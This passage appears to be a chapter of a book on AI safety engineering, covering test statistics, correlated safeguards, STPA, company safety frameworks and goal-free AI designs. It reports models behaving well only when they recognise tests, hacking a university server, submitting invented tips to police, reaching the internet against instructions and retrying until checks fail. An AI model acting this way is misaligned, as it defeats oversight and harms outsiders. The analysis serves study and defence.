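Before the shop puts its refund assistant in front of customers, testers hold 3,000 conversations with it and see no dangerous advice. If the assistant fails in a share p of conversations, and the tests are a random sample of the conversations it will have with customers, the chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)^3000

If a model's failure rate is 0.1%, its chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure is about 5%, and the chance is smaller at higher failure rates. After 3,000 clean tests, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives a quick estimate of this limit.

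That limit may not be strict enough, because an assistant that handles two million conversations a year could give dangerous advice in 2,000 of them without exceeding it. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the shop would need three million tests without a failure, and it would have to start over whenever the developer retrained the model.

Driverless cars are the best example of what this approach can achieve. In "Driving to Safety" (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills people no more often than American drivers do. Comparing injury rates takes fewer miles because injuries are much more common than deaths. Skorburg reports in *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026) that by June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human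 driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving on the same roads. Waymo began in suburban Phoenix, inside fixed boundaries, where the roads form a grid and the weather is predictable. The miles count as evidence because Waymo's cars drove them on the roads where people use the cars. Skorburg contrasts Waymo's cars with agents built on language models, which companies release with a wide range of abilities and much less reliability.

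The shop has no such boundaries. Suppose one message in 500 is about a dangerous product, and the assistant gives bad advice in 30% of those cases. Its overall failure rate is 0.06%, so it has about a one-in-six chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Then a newspaper reports that a popular kettle is faulty, and the share of messages about dangerous products rises to one in 20. The failure rate rises to 1.5%, which is 15 times the limit that the tests seemed to establish. The assistant hasn't changed and has no hidden aim. Testers could have avoided the mistake by running 3,000 tests on dangerous products alone.

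The limit also depends on how often the model recognises a test. If it behaves well in a share r of tests because it recognises them, it fails in only (1 − r)p of all tests, and 3,000 clean ones show only that p is at most

0.1% / (1 − r)

The limit is 2% if the model recognises 95% of the tests and 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, there is no limit. Testers therefore also have to estimate the recognition rate, r. A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to r because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes.

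### Checks that miss the same case

Engineers rarely rely on one safeguard. The shop might screen the assistant's replies with a filter for dangerous topics, a second model and a member of staff. Suppose each check misses one dangerous reply in 100. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss the same dangerous reply 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 of the time, or once in a million. If they always miss the same replies, the second and third checks add no protection, and one dangerous reply in 100 still gets through.

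The true figure usually lies somewhere between. For example, if 1% of dangerous replies are hard to spot, each check might miss half of those and about 0.5% of the rest, which is still 1% overall. All three checks would then miss an eighth of the hard ones, so one dangerous reply in 800 would reach a customer. That is more than a thousand times as many as the shop would expect from multiplying the three rates together.

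Different checks can fail together for an ordinary reason, such as relying on the same translation. Polish speakers who get an electric shock say that the current kicked them. If the shop's software translates their messages word for word before any of the checks, the filter, the model and the member of staff all read a puzzling complaint about a kettle that kicks instead of a report of an electric shock.

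Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents also had a shared cause. Anthropic found that all four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. It found the fourth incident there in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, found no other cases as serious. The seemingly tiny failure rate, four incidents in 481 million transcripts, is little help in estimating the risk in the next test that the same partner sets up wrongly. Because Claude did the reviewing, a bad argument that convinced the model in the transcript might also have convinced the reviewer.

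A goal can also be a shared cause of failures. A system that is trying to finish a task will tend to end up doing whatever the checks allow, whereas a crack in a seal doesn't move to avoid inspection. The system can do this without being clever. If each new attempt has a 1-in-800 chance of getting past the checks, a system that tries 800 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Engineers can remove most of this advantage by stopping the system at the first blocked attempt and having someone look at what it was doing. They would have little reason to do that for a device that failed at random, because its chance of failing would be the same small one on every attempt.

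### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that calculations of this kind start in the wrong place. Accidents often happen when every part works as specified, as with the navigation app that sent 2,800 vehicles an hour up a small road. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) quotes Leveson and Joel Moses calling safety "a control problem". An accident happens because something failed to enforce a constraint on the system's behavior, and the system includes the people who build, run and supervise it.

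Leveson's method for finding such failures in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). She and John Thomas describe its four steps in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The steps work as follows for the rig that sent the tip to the Philadelphia police.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and then the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. Here the losses would include a detective's wasted time and suspicion of an innocent person. The hazard is that the rig sends invented content to someone who will take it seriously, and the constraint is that it must send nothing to a website whose owner has not agreed. Dobbe and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't settle what counts as safe without the people affected. The police objected both to the tip and to how long they had to wait to hear about it, and an engineer could easily have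 left the delay off the list.

Next, they draw the control structure. Anthropic's staff give Claude instructions and can stop the rig, Claude gives commands to a browser, and the browser acts on the website. Web pages come back to Claude, and logs come back to the staff. Each controller has some picture of the thing it controls and some way of choosing actions. A thermostat has a temperature reading and a rule, and a person has beliefs and judgement. The drawing would also show that the police had no way to reply, because Claude had left the contact fields blank.

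In the third step, the analysts go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four categories for this.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the test rig |
|---|---|
| A controller gives it and causes a hazard | Claude submits an invented tip to a real police site |
| A controller fails to give it when it is needed | Staff do not stop the rig after a submission |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff look at the submission ten weeks later |
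| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The rig stays online after it has collected the pages it needs |

Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do each of these things. Claude might submit the tip because it thinks nobody will read it, because it gives too much weight to finishing the task, or because its instructions don't mention forms. The staff might fail to stop the rig because the logs don't alert anyone to a submission.

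The first three steps don't depend on whether Claude is an artifact or an agent, because they treat it as a controller, like the staff. For the police tip, the last step hardly depends on it either, because working from saved copies of web pages would prevent the hazard whatever the reason for the submission. William Young and Leveson defended a similar approach to security in 2014. They recommended focusing on the harmful states a system must avoid, since engineers have more control over those than over an attacker's motives.

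The approach is harder to apply to Mythos Preview, which broke into a university's server to finish a scientific analysis. Its job required live access to the internet, so no barrier could have allowed everything useful and blocked everything harmful. The analysts would have to rely partly on the model's own choices, and they need to know how it makes those choices to predict them. If it responds to a few situations in fixed ways, they can concentrate on the commands it tends to give then, but if it looks for whatever will finish the job, they have to consider any sequence of commands that would do so. A model with 20 tools has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible sequences of three tool calls, before counting what it types into each.

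The right repair for a controller's false picture of its situation also varies. In Anthropic's four incidents, engineers using STPA would quickly identify the false instruction that Claude had no internet access, and the obvious remedy is to tell the model the truth. But in AISI's replays, Mythos 5 kept attacking after the researchers had given it strong evidence that its target was real. Engineers using STPA can therefore leave the dispute unsettled wherever they can enforce a constraint without the model's cooperation. Elsewhere, STPA shows them which questions about the model they have to answer with experiments like AISI's.

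### What the companies rely on

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a combination of four safeguards for its most advanced models: training the model to behave as intended, limiting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the emphasis changes as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release, and the model has to pass a safety review before each move.

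During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment training alone can yet prevent harm. Containment works whether the model is a device or an agent. But OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out, which makes most sense if the contained model might look for one too. Once staff start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The safeguards that depend least on the model's goals are then weaker, and OpenAI relies more on how the model behaves.

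The company has also changed how it stops a model. On 20 September, its monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a research model had reached the outside internet. A person began checking three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours after that. In STPA's terms, the right command came too late. A central control can now cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and 日本時事新聞 reports that detecting internet access now stops the job automatically. The automatic stop probably matters more, because most of the delay in September came before anyone stopped the job.

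OpenAI aspires to go further and write safety cases, which *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". Other dangerous industries already use them. In a safety case for the refund assistant, a developer might claim that the assistant gives dangerous advice in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, offer the 3,000 clean tests as evidence, and argue that the tests resemble real use. Writing out that last argument makes a safety case more useful than a test score, because critics can see what to challenge. OpenAI says safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The format comes from the engineering of artifacts, but a safety case for an advanced model also has to consider what the model might be trying to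 do.

Anthropic attempts something like this in its August risk report. The report's first claim about misalignment is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act against the company's interests without the company noticing. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably prevent most catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. This is the agent framing, presented as a numbered list of claims, much as an engineer might list the safeguards on a reactor. But if the first claim is false, several of the others become weaker too, because Anthropic's failure to find severe misalignment is good evidence only if its models couldn't have hidden it.

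An ordinary lapse can undermine the same kind of document even if no model has a motive to undermine it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. As a result, it had to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

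METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers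 did not change their conclusions.

The argument that a model is too limited to cause serious harm works under both descriptions, because it doesn't depend on whether the model has goals. But it stops holding as models improve. METR (2025) relied partly on this argument when it reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were rising rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The evidence that could replace the argument isn't ready. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well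 on those tests.

### The model as an insider

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, advised companies to treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control, according to The Next Web's "Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks" (2026). He also said an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task.

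This comes close to the agent framing, since an insider is usually an employee who makes choices. But Nadella's two worries don't require the model to have bad goals. A clerk can type the wrong account number, and a thief can steal a clerk's password. Companies have long dealt with both by giving each person only the access the job needs, keeping records, and requiring a second person to approve large payments. These controls work on a model without anyone having to decide what it wants.

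Still, requiring two approvals protects a bank less when both come from copies of the same model. Suppose one clerk in 1,000 is dishonest. If a bank chooses two clerks at random to approve each payment, both will be dishonest only about once in a million payments. Now suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that training has given a model a tendency to approve fraudulent payments. Two copies of that model will either both have the tendency or both lack it, so the second approval leaves the risk at one in 1,000. The bank would do better to have a person or another company's model give the second approval, though two companies' models may share flaws if they learned from similar data. The problem grows with the number of copies. OpenAI, for example, combined 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids.

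Threats also work less well on models. A clerk tempted to steal has a career and perhaps a family to think about, while nobody has shown that a model would behave better for fear of losing its position. But a bank can return a model to an earlier situation, as AISI did with Mythos 5, and vary one fact at a time to see whether it would approve the same payment again, which is impossible with a clerk.

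### Building systems without goals

Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by building AI without goals of its own. The assumptions behind ordinary reliability engineering might then still hold however capable the systems became.

Eric Drexler made such a proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might design a circuit, another might test it, and others might develop new services. Together they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, but none would need a long-term aim. Bruiger (2021) summarises the idea in *The Value Alignment Problem* and adds that putting many skills into one autonomous agent makes the agent simpler to use but harder to align.

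Bruiger goes further and claims that only a system that produces and maintains itself, as a living thing does, can have goals of its own. On this view, a machine has no concept of its existence, so it won't protect itself unless someone tells it to optimise without allowing any obstruction. But training by reward can favour behaviour that gets past obstructions even if nobody gives that order. Mythos Preview worked around a missing tool, which did not require it to care about its existence. Bruiger concedes that it is hard to know what a neural network is set up to do.

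The shop could follow Drexler and split its refund assistant into a model that sorts the messages, an ordinary program that applies the refund policy, and a second model that writes the reply. None of these parts would have enough information to wear down customers with requests for photos. But if the shop added a service that adjusted the parts every week to reduce the cost of refunds, the system as a whole might start doing that. As Fourie notes, people may impose different ends at different levels of a system, and these can conflict. Bounded parts help because engineers can test them separately, but somebody also has to check what the combined system is selecting for.

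The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different design in "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" (2025). Their Scientist AI would explain what it observes instead of acting on it. It would have one part that proposes theories about the world and another that uses them to answer questions. It would keep several theories in mind at once, weighted by how well each fits the evidence. To estimate the chance that an action does harm, it would calculate

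P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest using this as a guardrail on other AI systems, which would block any action whose risk was above a set limit.

When a model is about to attack a software project, such a guardrail might assign a 90% probability to the project's maintainer being simulated and 10% to his being real. If an attack would do no harm in the first case and would do harm 80% of the time in the second, the risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail blocks the attack. Mythos 5 treated the question of whether the maintainer was real as settled once it had an argument for the convenient answer. A guardrail of this kind has no task to finish, so it has no reason to prefer that answer. But if it is uncertain about most actions, it may block so many that people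 raise the limit or switch it off.

Whether a Scientist AI would lack goals depends on how people train and use it. By Butlin's definition, it would have none if training rewarded only accurate answers and those answers had no effect on what came next. A system that learns to predict people may also learn to imitate their goals, so Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to explain what people write without imitating them. But someone could still write a program that asks it which action is most likely to make a company money, takes that action, reports the result and asks again. The system would then be part of an agent, even if it had no goals on its own.

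People have a strong incentive to write that program. In a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", Gwern Branwen argued that agents will beat tools commercially because they can act without waiting for a person. If a job takes 10,000 steps and a person needs a minute to approve each one, the approvals alone take about 167 hours. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent, because they can choose what to look up, compute or practise next.

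Events have mostly gone as Branwen expected. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), which looks back at the year after the book of that name appeared, describes 2025 as the year when agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex became prominent and able to automate software tasks that take hours. This doesn't refute Drexler or Bengio, whose proposals were partly about what people should build. Waymo's cars also show that a company can sell a capable system with a narrow job. But a safety plan that depends on nobody building general agents is already out of date. A guardrail can still be useful, because it works alongside agents instead of replacing them.

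### What each mistake costs

An engineer who treats an agent as a device tends to stop looking too soon. After a model breaks into a system, the engineer closes the route it used, reruns the test and sees no break-in. But if the model was looking for any route that would finish its task, the fix has only changed which one it will use. The engineer may also multiply the failure rates of several checks as if they were independent, when one persistent system could get past them all. Or the engineer may trust 3,000 clean results from tests that the model recognised as tests.

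Companies can make this mistake in public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is about a letter in which the company told Congress that incidents where Claude had hacked outsiders were better explained by a misconfiguration than by misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration was real and explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why Claude kept going once there. A legislator who relied on the letter might have supported only rules about test set-ups.

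Treating a device as an agent wastes effort on motives. A team that saw the police tip as a lie might spend months training Claude to be more honest while the rig went on visiting live websites. It might read meaning into details such as the name field, which could have been blank for no interesting reason. It might also trust the model too much, since people who think of a system as an agent naturally ask it what it would do. In AISI's replays, the models' good answers about an attack poorly predicted whether they would carry it out. A company that says its model chose to do something can also draw attention away from the people who gave the model access to a police website.

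The cost of each mistake depends heavily on what the system can reach. Suppose that guarding against a system that looks for ways around its controls costs an extra £20,000 a year and works perfectly. For a coding agent that could do £1 million of damage, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of that damage without it is more than 2% a year. For a refund assistant that can lose the shop at most £10,000 a year, it isn't worth buying even if the assistant is certain to look for ways around its controls, so the shop would do better to lower the limit on refunds.

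These two mistakes also become visible at different times. Unnecessary precautions show up in the budget every month and slow down staff, who will complain about them. A company that overlooks an agent's persistence finds out only after an incident, and in Philadelphia a much less serious incident took ten weeks to discover. A company that adjusts its safeguards in response to complaints will therefore tend to remove too many.
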